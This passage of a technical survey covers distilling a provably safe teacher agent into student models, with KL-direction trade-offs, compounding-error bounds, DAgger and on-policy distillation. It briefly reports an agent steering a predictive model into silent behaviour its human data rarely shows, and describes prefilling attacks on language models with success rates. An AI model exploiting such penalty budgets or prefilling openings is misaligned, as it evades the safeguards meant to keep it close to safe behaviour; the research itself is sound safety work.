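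Under a cap of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a tutor who stays silent like this, so the agent was probably further from people than from the base policy that models them. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes 20.7 nats, slightly more than the larger cap. With the same total cap, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, which is a good reason to state limits per run rather than per token.

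The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that the people who generated the data would rarely produce. In the proof, the behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward, but silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test that step. Solomonoff induction is also very different from any network in use. The finding matters most for a student that is later trained for reward, since plain imitation doesn't search for such patterns.

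Critics have mostly objected to the goal of staying close to human behaviour. A person can reward an AI for curing malaria or winning at chess even if it takes some steps that no person would, and a policy tied to human behaviour would give up those steps. Cohen and colleagues concede that their approach limits superhuman performance. One reply is that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour too. Another suggestion is to apply the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, in the hope that a tutor that stays silent would stand out, but it isn't obvious that odd behaviour would produce improbable summaries. Cohen and colleagues would replace the Bayesian imitator with a conservative one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

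### Does the textbook picture hold for large networks?

The car example depends on a student that can form only one peak. In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model assigns probabilities to a list of tokens and can form peaks on any number of them. In their small simulations, students trained with either direction matched the teacher's distribution after 200 passes through the data, whatever the distribution's shape. But large models rarely train for nearly that long, and the two directions change the student's distribution in different ways before it matches the teacher's.

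Wu and colleagues derive how strongly each direction changes the student's score for an action, where p is now the teacher's probability for that action and q the student's. Under forward KL, the gradient is q − p. Under reverse KL, it is q[ln(q/p) − R], where R is the current reverse KL. For the student that asks for help once in a million times when the teacher asks 5% of the time, forward KL pushes up the score for asking with a strength of 0.05, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.00001, which is about 4,600 times weaker. But for an action with probability 10⁻⁹ under the teacher and 1% under the student, reverse KL pushes the score down about 16 times harder than forward KL. So when training stops early, a student trained with reverse KL may not have learned the teacher's rare precautions, even if the network could represent them.

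Results on learning new facts fit this account. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two directions on a 3-billion-parameter language model. On news the model didn't already know, it reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. The gap was smaller on tool use, which the model could already partly do (66% against 56%).

The choice of direction also matters when the student has too little capacity to match the teacher. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) replace the bell curves with a simple network that has to predict the next token in many contexts using shared weights. The direction makes almost no difference when there are few contexts and the student can match the teacher, but the results differ when there are more. They measure this difference by entropy, the average uncertainty of a distribution,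 which is zero when one outcome is certain. They prove that once forward-KL training has settled, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. The extra uncertainty includes probability on tokens the teacher wouldn't choose, which is bad for avoidance. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but raises it if the task is hard enough. They didn't see that exception in their experiments on large language models, where forward KL raised average entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher they tried.

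*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing. On competition mathematics, the teacher was quite uncertain (entropy of at least 1) at 18.5% of tokens, while the student trained with reverse KL was that uncertain at only 6.8%.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of variety. Zhao and colleagues distilled models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, also on mathematics. Average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL, and in one comparison it was 42.7% rather than 34.3%. But the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts was no higher with reverse KL when training covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and slightly lower when training covered up to 4,096. In the 4,096-token setting, the reverse-KL student's entropy also fell close to zero, and its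 answers often ran to the maximum length allowed. After further training with reinforcement learning, one reverse-KL student's accuracy fell from about 45% to 36%, while its forward-KL counterpart's rose from about 40% to 45%. A developer who chose between these two on accuracy straight after distillation would have picked the one that ended up less accurate.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL, based on distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter model into a 546-million-parameter one. The student's prediction loss was 2.42 nats per token with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The comparison is fair if the goal is a good predictor, but it favours the student trained with forward KL because prediction loss is itself a forward measure.

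The choice is less clear when training combines a KL penalty with a reward. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a forward-KL penalty preserved several styles of solution, while a reverse-KL penalty preserved only one. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, the reverse-KL models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that a weak penalty in either direction can concentrate the model on a few answers, because the reward also shapes the distribution that training aims for. This is mainly a concern when adding a reward, and less of one for distillation, where the target is the teacher's distribution.

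The textbook account is therefore wrong about where a flexible student ends up after enough training. It is fairly accurate for students that are too small or stop training too early, which probably includes most students of a slow, theoretically defined teacher.

### Calibrated doubt

A calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The direction of KL affects whether a student keeps its teacher's calibration, especially if the teacher has information that the student lacks. Suppose the safe route is on the left 80% of the time. The teacher can see a map and is always 99% sure of the correct side, while the student has no map. Minimizing forward KL gives the student the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, which is 79% for the left, so the student is calibrated. Minimizing reverse KL gives it a geometric average of 94%, which makes it badly overconfident.

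Forward KL wouldn't help if the teacher also stated its confidence in words, because a student that copied "99% sure" would misjudge itself with either divergence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied students whose teachers had seen extra material, such as a worked solution. After distillation with reverse KL, one student's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, and its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the teacher's extra information, but the model was overconfident before distillation, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. When they replaced the teacher's stated confidence with the student's own measured success rate, the student's confidence fell to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*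 (2026), a survey, describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested.

### When to mix the two

For a student that won't match its teacher exactly, reverse KL is the better choice for avoidance, and forward KL for caution and variety. Forward KL is also better for calibrated doubt, provided the doubt is in the student's probabilities and not only in its words. Most safety guarantees need both avoidance and caution, which is a good reason to use a weighted sum of the two divergences. If half the forward KL plus half the reverse KL comes to 0.01 nats over a run, each is at most 0.02. A catastrophe that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the teacher then has at most about a 0.15% chance under the student, and a student that never asks for help still has an infinite loss if the teacher sometimes does. Zhao and colleagues found that a large forward share in such a sum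 prevented the collapse in entropy when training covered long answers, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative, compares the teacher and the student each with a mixture of the two. It seems like the same compromise between forward and reverse KL, but it is never infinite. In its equal-weight form, a divergence of 0.01 nats over a run allows the student to cause the catastrophe in about 3% of runs, and a student that never asks for help has a divergence of less than 0.02 nats in the state where the teacher asks 5% of the time. Zucchet and Linderman found that adjusting the weight in the general form changes entropy smoothly early in training but abruptly by the end, so a weight chosen in a short trial may behave differently in a full run.

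Shortcuts in computing the loss can remove the protection. To save memory, engineers often compare only the teacher's most probable actions and rescale both distributions to sum to one over those actions. A student could then give 10% of its probability to a forbidden action outside the list without changing the loss.

Jin and colleagues use reverse KL everywhere and add forward KL only where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. Compared with ordinary reverse-KL distillation, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.4 to 5 percentage points, depending on the student's size. The method preserves variety well, but it would miss a rare request for help. A teacher that asks for help 5% of the time in some state, and otherwise always takes the same action, has an entropy of only 0.2 there, so forward KL would not be added. To preserve caution,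 engineers would do better to list the states where the teacher takes precautions and apply forward KL in all of them, whatever the teacher's entropy.

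## Training on the teacher's own runs and how errors compound

Behaviour cloning is supervised imitation in which the student learns only from the teacher's own runs. Engineers record n runs and train the student to minimize the logarithmic loss, to which each recorded decision adds −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's action. A decision with q = 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with q = 0.01 adds about 4.6. The engineers then measure the student's error on teacher runs kept out of training, and deploy the student without consulting the teacher again.

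With enough runs, minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing forward KL. The method suits a slow teacher because all the slow computation happens before deployment. Its weakness is that training and testing both use the teacher's state distribution, while the deployed student's own actions affect which states it reaches.

### The T² bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much compounding errors can hurt a student. Suppose a run has T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with a deterministic teacher in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher encounters. The student's expected total penalty is then at most T²ε above the teacher's.

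1. Let ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T be the chances of a disagreement at each decision of a teacher's run. Their average is ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. The student's first departure happens in a situation that the teacher would also have reached. The chance that it happens at decision t is therefore at most ε_t.
3. There is no extra cost before the first departure. From decision t onwards there are T − t + 1 decisions, and each can cost at most 1 more than the teacher's.
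4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T, which is no more than T × Tε = T²ε.

For the student with T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1, on a scale where the worst possible run scores 100.

Now suppose the task is to cross a tightrope in 100 decisions. The student slips with probability 10⁻⁴ at each decision, and from a slip onward every decision has a cost of 1. About 1% of runs contain a slip, which affects about 50 decisions on average, so the expected cost is about 0.5. The cost reaches the full bound only if the slips come at the start. A student that slips only at the first decision, in 1% of runs, has the same average error of 10⁻⁴ but an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the student recovered immediately after each slip, the expected cost would be only 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01. The same test result can therefore correspond to expected costs that differ by a factor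 of 100. Permanent slips also make long tasks much worse. If the student is equally likely to slip at each decision, lengthening the task to 1,000 decisions raises the expected cost from about 0.5 to about 48.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm the quadratic growth and cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. During training the program receives the correct previous symbol as input, but in use it receives its own last output, so one error makes the following symbols wrong until a second error cancels the first. With T = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴, their formula gives 0.50 expected mistakes, about the same as in the tightrope example.

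Whether a mistake is permanent depends on the student as well as the task. A careful driver who drifts onto the gravel shoulder would steer back, but a student that has no examples of steering back may stay there for the rest of the run.

### How logarithmic loss removed the horizon

For over a decade, the T² bound was the usual explanation of why behaviour cloning fails on long tasks. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that the bound can be made independent of the horizon. Their argument treats a whole run as a single sample. Because the environment contributes the same factor to a run's probability for every student, the student with the lowest logarithmic loss also gives the complete recorded runs the highest probability. Choosing this student is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians already had bounds on how fast that converges as the number of samples grows.

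The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P is a run's probability under the teacher and Q its probability under the student. If training on n runs picks the best of M candidate students, one of which is the teacher's exact policy, the squared distance is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a deterministic teacher, the chance that the student departs from it at any point in a run is also at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, this limit is 33.6/n, so about 3,400 training runs are enough to hold departures to 1% of runs, whether a run lasts 100 decisions or 10,000.

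The T² bound still holds, but it is stated in terms of the student's error per decision, ε, while the new theorem directly limits the share of runs that contain any departure from the teacher. If the student departs with the same small probability at every decision of every run, keeping departures to 1% of runs requires an ε of about 10⁻⁴ for runs of 100 decisions and about 10⁻⁶ for runs of 10,000.

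The result assumes realizability, meaning that one of the candidates is exactly the teacher's policy. It also requires a ceiling on the total reward for a run that doesn't grow with T, as when a run earns 1 for a solved mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. In the tightrope example, the total can reach T, so one factor of T returns. The class of candidates must not grow with T either. A single network that makes every decision satisfies this, but 100 separate networks with a million candidates each would need about 80 times as many runs. Finally, training has to find the candidate with the lowest loss.

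A real network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^(16,000,000) possible settings, so the formula requires about 2.2 billion runs to hold departures to 1%. Networks often learn from far fewer runs, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

The guarantee is even weaker for rare events. Lowering the limit on departures to 10⁻⁹ per run would take about 34 billion training runs even for the class of a million candidates, over ten times the three billion catastrophe-free runs that would establish the student's safety by direct testing. Although horizon-free learning makes long tasks no harder than short ones, a one-in-a-billion guarantee is impractical for both.

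### When no available student matches the teacher

A student of a slow theoretical agent will rarely satisfy realizability, because it is usually too small to match the teacher or has less information. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates the resulting error from two others. More data reduces the error from a limited sample, and better training reduces the error from an imperfect search among candidates, but neither reduces the error that remains when no candidate matches the teacher.

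Training with logarithmic loss can then favor the student that departs from the teacher in more runs. Suppose student A copies the teacher exactly except in one run in 10,000, where it guesses between two actions at every decision. Student B gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.99994 at every decision. Over 100 decisions, the average loss per run is 0.0069 for A and 0.0060 for B, so training favors B, even though B departs from the teacher in 0.6% of runs and A in only 0.01%. Over 1,000 decisions, training still favors B, which now departs in 5.8% of runs, while A's rate is unchanged. A has the higher loss because the loss increases with every decision at which A guesses, although a single wrong guess is enough to make the run depart from the teacher.

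Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this problem is general. The student that logarithmic loss selects can be about T times as far from the teacher, in squared Hellinger distance, as the best available student. If candidates can give an action zero probability, the ratio has no limit, because even an otherwise good candidate has infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a single recorded action. The researchers fix this second problem by smoothing the loss. This requires the teacher's probability for each action, which is usually available in distillation.

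The factor of T is much harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no loss that sums a separate term for each decision can avoid it, including the losses used by methods that question the teacher during training. An estimator that compares whole runs avoids the factor, but the optimization it requires is impractical. For a simple family of sequence models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor. With only two possible actions, more computation can reduce it to about T/K for any fixed K.

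In *To Distill or Decide*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for this growth in simulated robots. Their teachers controlled a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid with full access to the simulator's state. The students had only the three most recent camera images, which don't always reveal that state. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 decisions, with five training runs for each setting, and rescaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a shortfall that still grows with the horizon is a sign of compounding. The shortfall grew strongly with behaviour cloning and less with DAgger, which also trains on the teacher's answers in situations the student reaches.

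Foster and colleagues found that the horizon had little effect on behaviour cloning in similar tasks where the student could match the teacher. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, where the student cannot match the teacher, may be the main reason behaviour cloning gets worse over long horizons, rather than too little data. That seems plausible, although the evidence comes from comparing two separate studies rather than two versions of one experiment.

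Their theory also suggests that missing information matters most when earlier readings can't make up for it. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ at each decision. If the robot moves predictably, earlier readings help to correct a bad one, and the ideal student's total shortfall stays around δ however long the run is. If each state is unrelated to the last, earlier readings don't help, and the difference between student and teacher over a run of T decisions grows with δT. In this second case, with δ = 0.001 and T = 100, the student could depart from the teacher in around one run in ten, even with unlimited data.

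Misspecification also changes which behaviour is worth copying. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues observe that a student may not be able to "walk on a tightrope" as well as the teacher. If there is also a bridge, an unsteady student should take it, but the records of a teacher that always uses the rope won't include the bridge. They also don't show which of the student's unavoidable mistakes would be serious. To find that out, the student has to act in the environment or a simulator.

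### When the recorded teacher is noisy

The theorem about the teacher may describe an exact agent, while the recorded runs come from a program that approximates it, for example by sampling possible futures. Such a program will sometimes choose an action that the exact agent wouldn't.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, 2026) model this as a clean teacher whose action comes from some other distribution with probability η at each decision. The student must perform as well as the clean teacher but can learn only from the noisy runs. In the worst case, the number of runs required is proportional to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ⁺². For T = 100, this multiplies the number of runs by 2.8 when η is 1%, by about 46,000 when it is 10%, and by 7.7 billion when it is 20%. The growth becomes serious once η is well above 1/T. This worst case applies to every method that learns only from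 recorded runs, even if the clean teacher is deterministic and the engineers know exactly how the noise works.

The difficulty is clearest in a task where one wrong action permanently takes the agent off the correct path. A run then records the right final decision only if every earlier decision was free of noise. With a 10% chance of noise at each decision, 100 noise-free decisions in a row happen in about one in 38,000 runs, so nearly all the data about late decisions come from situations off the correct path.

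Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, showing its intermediate steps. The clean teacher was almost perfect. To make a noisy one, they corrupted each token with probability 0.2 until the first error, then every token after it. Even a 31-token answer would be free of errors only about once in 1,000 attempts. Behaviour cloning learned faster than any other method from the clean teacher, but learned nothing from the noisy one, even after more than a million interactions. Their method, which queries the noisy teacher about the student's attempts, reached perfect accuracy.

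They also distilled a language model with 1 billion parameters into one with 270 million, using school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 60% of the problems with ordinary sampling and none with much more random sampling. The student cloned from the more random answers also solved none. This is a harsh test because the noisy teacher never reached a correct answer. The addition task is much closer to the case of a slightly inaccurate planner.

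The noise is a problem only if the guarantee applies only to the clean teacher. If someone can prove the approximate program itself safe, its runs are the right ones to copy, including its random choices. Otherwise, engineers should reduce the noise before recording, for instance by giving the planner more samples per decision. Reducing the noise from 10% to 1% cuts the worst-case requirement by a factor of more than 16,000, which could easily justify a slower program.

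### When actions are continuous

The bounds so far rely on the student matching the teacher's action exactly most of the time. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, that almost never happens. If the teacher steers 4 degrees and the student steers 4.0001, that counts as a disagreement, so ε is close to 1 and the T² bound is useless. We could instead measure the distance between the two actions, but small distances can grow exponentially over a run.

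Suppose a car's sideways drift is x, and without steering it shrinks by 10% at every step. The teacher starts with no drift and never steers, so its records contain only x = 0. A student learns to steer by 0.0001 + 0.2x, which means its error is just 0.0001 in every situation the teacher reached. But its drift now follows the rule

next x = 0.9x + 0.2x + 0.0001 = 1.1x + 0.0001,

and after 100 steps it is 13.8. A student that always steered by 0.0001 would have the same error on the teacher's records, and its drift would never exceed 0.001. The data can't distinguish the two students, because the teacher never drifted.

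In this example an engineer could choose the student that reacts less. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems where that option isn't available. There are two possible environments, each with its own teacher. Both environments are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, and each teacher keeps its own environment stable. But either teacher would destabilize the other's environment, and the records don't show which environment is the real one. Doing nothing would be stable in both but a poor imitation of the teacher. Any smooth, deterministic student that imitates well therefore risks exponentially growing errors in one of them.

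The result covers every method that learns only from the teacher's runs, as long as the student is smooth and any randomness in its actions doesn't depend on the state. More elaborate students can avoid the problem in this particular construction, but if the environment is unstable without the teacher's control, no type of student can avoid it in the worst case. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, so engineers with an exact simulator could in principle avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation.

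In a simulation of one such problem, an ordinary cloned network drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time. Random actions or no control gave larger errors at first but eventually gave smaller errors than every trained student, because the environment corrected itself when left alone.

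Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies. The first, action chunking, has the student choose a sequence of actions and carry out the whole sequence before observing the state again. During the sequence, the student can't react wrongly to its own drift, and a stable environment shrinks the drift. They prove that long enough chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially if the environment is stable without feedback. Many robots approximately meet this condition because a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards the position the policy outputs.

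The other remedy changes the data by adding small random disturbances to the teacher's actions in some runs, while recording the actions the teacher intended. The student then has examples of how the teacher corrects small deviations. (Sriraman and colleagues' noise instead corrupts the recorded action.) This remedy works even if the environment is unstable by itself, provided that the teacher can recover from the disturbances. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, adding enough noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the teacher. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than those methods.

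Disturbing the teacher's runs can also invalidate its safety guarantee, because the theorem may hold only when the environment carries out the teacher's actions exactly. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but on a real machine, engineers would need a guarantee that holds under the disturbances before they collect the data.

### Telling which case applies

Plotting the student's shortfall against the horizon T, as Song and colleagues did, is a good first test of how errors compound. Engineers should train a new student at each horizon on the same number of teacher runs, then divide its total shortfall by T. On the tightrope, suppose 1% of runs contain a slip at every horizon, in line with the horizon-free theorem, and the slips are evenly spread. The shortfall per decision is then about 0.005 at both T = 100 and T = 400. If instead the chance of a slip at each decision, ε, stays at 10⁻⁴,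 the shortfall per decision rises from 0.005 to 0.020. Exponential growth is much steeper. The drifting car is off course by 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100. The plot is only informative while the shortfall is well below its maximum, because a student that fails early in every run also produces a flat line.

A rising line can have several causes. If more teacher runs flatten it, the student had too little data. If a larger student or better sensors help and more runs don't, misspecification is more likely the cause. To check for noise, engineers can give the planner the same situation several times, or give it more computation, and see whether its choice changes. For continuous actions, they can nudge the student off course in a simulator and measure whether the deviation shrinks or grows.

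It is also useful to compare the student's error in the teacher's situations with its error in its own. Engineers store the situations that the student reaches and ask the teacher, offline, what it would have done in each. For continuous control, Zhang and colleagues instead start the student and teacher from the same state and measure how far their runs diverge. Suppose a driving student errs in 0.01% of the teacher's situations and, once it reaches the shoulder, errs at every decision until the run ends. Over 100 decisions, its error in its own situations is about 0.5%, fifty times higher. The teacher knows how to get back to the road, so its answers in those situations would be valuable training data. In the tightrope example, errors accumulate in the same way, but the teacher has no useful answer to give after a fall, so the student can only improve by slipping less often.

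## Correcting the student in the situations it reaches itself

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets a cloned student drift onto the gravel shoulder and then asks the teacher how to get back. As Ross and colleagues describe it, the method works in rounds:

1. Run the teacher, record its action in each situation, and train a first student on the records.
2. Run a mixture of the two. At each decision the teacher acts with probability β, and otherwise the student does.
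3. Ask the teacher for its action in every situation reached, whichever of the two acted.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller β, and at the end keep the student that does best in validation runs.

As β shrinks, more of the data comes from states the student reaches and less from states the teacher reaches. The simplest version sets β to zero from the second round on and often works best.

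One DAgger experiment is close to distilling a slow theoretical agent. The teacher was a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. that had the game's internal state and could simulate the results of its moves exactly, while the student had only features of the screen. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned student had no examples of standing right next to one, and it often got stuck there. Training on more planner runs didn't help. DAgger students eventually learned to get free, because each time they got stuck, the planner's choice of move was added to the training data. In a racing game on a track floating in space, a cloned student kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, while a DAgger student never fell after 15 rounds of training.

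The Mario planner had to label 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds, or 100,000 in all. At a minute per decision, that would take one machine 69 days. Labeling the same amount of data for cloning would take as long, but the engineers could finish it before training, whereas DAgger needs the teacher again after every round.

### From T² to uT

The theory treats the rounds as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a student, whose loss is its rate of disagreement with the teacher in the situations that this student reaches. Regret is the average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single candidate, chosen afterwards using all the data. A learner has *no regret* if this difference goes to zero as the rounds continue. Retraining on all the data so far gives no regret when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl). The loss is strongly convex for the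 linear students in these experiments but not for neural networks.

The game scores each student on the situations it reaches itself, so a no-regret learner has to produce students that do well when they choose the actions. If some candidate disagrees with the teacher in only a fraction ε of all the situations collected, the students' average disagreement in the situations they reach themselves eventually falls to about ε or less, and at least one student is no worse than that average.

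Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the teacher makes every later decision.

1. Start with runs in which the teacher makes all T decisions, and hand the decisions over to the student one at a time, beginning with the first.
2. Handing over decision t changes the cost only if the student disagrees with the teacher at that point, in a situation the student itself has reached. The teacher still makes the later decisions, so the change is at most u.
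3. The chances of disagreement over the whole run add up to Tε, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

With T = 100, ε = 10⁻⁴ and u = 3, the bound is 0.03, compared with 1 for behaviour cloning.

A bound of 0.03 is harder to reach than it looks from the formula, because ε is now an error rate in the student's own situations, which are often more difficult. A student that errs in 1% of them has a bound of 3. Any remaining regret also adds to ε. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take something like 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while Ross and colleagues ran 20. Engineers therefore can't get ε from the theorem and should measure it on fresh runs of the finished student.

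### Mistakes the teacher can undo

Ross and colleagues point out that u doesn't grow with the horizon if the teacher can return within a few steps to the kind of situation it would have been in anyway. For a driver who needs three decisions to regain the lane, u is about 3. On the tightrope, a slip at the first decision results in a loss of 100 even if a perfect teacher takes over immediately. So u equals T, the bound is 100 × 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 1, and the gain over cloning disappears.

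The same proof applies to catastrophes if we give a run a cost of 1 when it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Then u is the most that one wrong action can raise the probability of a catastrophe if the teacher takes over afterwards. If a single action can cause the catastrophe outright, u is 1 and the student's bound is about 0.01, as it was under the transfer inequality. But if theorists can prove that u is at most 10⁻⁶ in every situation the student reaches, the student adds at most 10⁻⁶ × 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ to the teacher's probability of 10⁻⁹.

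This bounds the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million event for a student that agrees with its teacher only 99.99% of the time, a level of agreement that a test of ordinary size can establish. The proof about the teacher is the difficult part, because it has to hold from every situation the student gets into, including those it reaches after several mistakes. A car that has already drifted to the edge of a cliff breaks the condition, since one more wrong action there is fatal even if the teacher takes over afterwards.

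### Where the student may make its mistakes

The student has to make mistakes before it can be corrected. In the racing game, a kart that falls off the track is simply put back on it, but a real vehicle can't be reset this way. Sharing control with the teacher only partly reduces the danger. If an early student errs in 1% of its decisions, about 63% of 100-decision runs contain an error. If the teacher makes a randomly chosen half of the decisions, about 39% of runs still do.

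A simulator removes the danger and can also give the teacher information that the student will never have. Song and colleagues trained their walking robots this way. DAgger did about as well as reinforcement learning when the simulated motion was nearly deterministic, but became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors. They also found that a teacher trained with extra motor noise could produce a better student than the teacher that performed best on the task. However, the noise-trained teacher is a different agent and would need its own safety theorem.

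A simulator also can't reveal mistakes that depend on something it leaves out. For example, if the simulated floor is never wet, the teacher never labels the correct action for a skid on a wet floor.

### On-policy distillation

When a language model answers a question, the situation at each step is the text so far, and its mistakes in training usually harm no one. On-policy distillation therefore lets the student write the answer. The teacher then supplies its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them, usually by minimizing reverse KL. This is in effect DAgger with β set to zero and more informative labels, except that it usually discards old answers instead of accumulating them. If the teacher is a language model, it can provide all the labels in one pass over the finished text, but a teacher that searches before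 each decision would have to repeat the search at every token.

Giving a weak student full control from the start can waste the teacher's labels on hopeless runs. For this reason, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) returned to mixing teacher and student actions. Its students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had to fix bugs in real software over many turns of searching, editing and testing. At each turn either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. The teacher supplied the action to imitate at every turn, even when the student acted. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems.

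| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In situations that the 4B student reached itself, cloning reduced its average reverse KL from the teacher from 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, but the figure rose again to about 0.126 as training continued. With mixed turns it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this rise if the cloned student was getting better at matching the teacher on the teacher's runs but worse on its own. Even 0.10 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a run of 1,000 tokens, while a safety bound of the kind worked out for KL divergences needs a total closer to 0.01. The students trained with mixed turns are better programmers than the cloned ones, but they are still much too far from the teacher for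 such a bound to carry over its safety guarantee.

### A noisy teacher

Correction helps most when the teacher is an imprecise version of the agent in the theorem. When the teacher acts in a recorded run, one noisy action can spoil the rest of the run. If the student acts and the teacher only supplies labels, a noisy answer spoils one label but doesn't affect the run. With enough labels, the action the teacher would choose without noise can be distinguished from the errors.

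Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. It gives every candidate student a weight, runs the weighted mixture, asks the noisy teacher about each situation reached, and raises the weights of candidates that predicted the answers well. If the clean teacher is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions, a variant of NAIL needs a number of runs that doesn't depend on the horizon, even if the engineers don't know how the noise works. Suppose there are a million candidates, noise affects up to 20% of answers, no action receives more than a tenth of that noise, and the target is a departure in about 1% of runs. Ignoring constants, the variant needs roughly 2,300 runs, while learning from recorded runs of 100 decisions could take ten trillion runs in the worst case. If the clean teacher itself randomizes, NAIL's general guarantee grows with T², which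 is far better than exponential growth on long tasks.

Nobody can keep a separate weight for every possible neural network, so the experiments used ordinary gradient training on a loss suggested by the theory. On the addition task with 20% noise, neither cloning nor standard on-policy distillation learned anything. The successful version differed mainly in having the student always take its most probable token instead of sampling one. A student that matches a noisy teacher's probabilities and then samples from them will make the teacher's random errors too. On the school mathematics problems, only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything from the more random teacher. Engineers should therefore collect corrections with the student choosing actions exactly as it will after deployment.

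### Whether safe behaviour transfers better

Two experiments from 2026 tested on-policy distillation for safety, though neither teacher had been proven safe. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OPSA, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a safety instruction added to its prompt. The student answers without the instruction and learns to match what the teacher would have written next. The instruction has to make the teacher safer than the student, so the researchers tried 30 versions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a check on three models with three instructions each, the instruction with the higher rate always produced the less harmful student.

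Averaged over five models, OPSA did better than training on a fixed set of safe answers that the same model had written to the same kind of prompts. It was 4 points better on a score that counts both harmful answers and needless refusals, and 3 points better on reasoning. It did especially well against prefilling, an attack that writes the opening of a harmful answer and makes the model continue. On the smallest DeepSeek model the attack succeeded 3.6% of the time, down from 14.3%, and on two of the Qwen models it never succeeded. OPSA students had practised recovering from their own bad openings, and prefilling puts them in a similar position.

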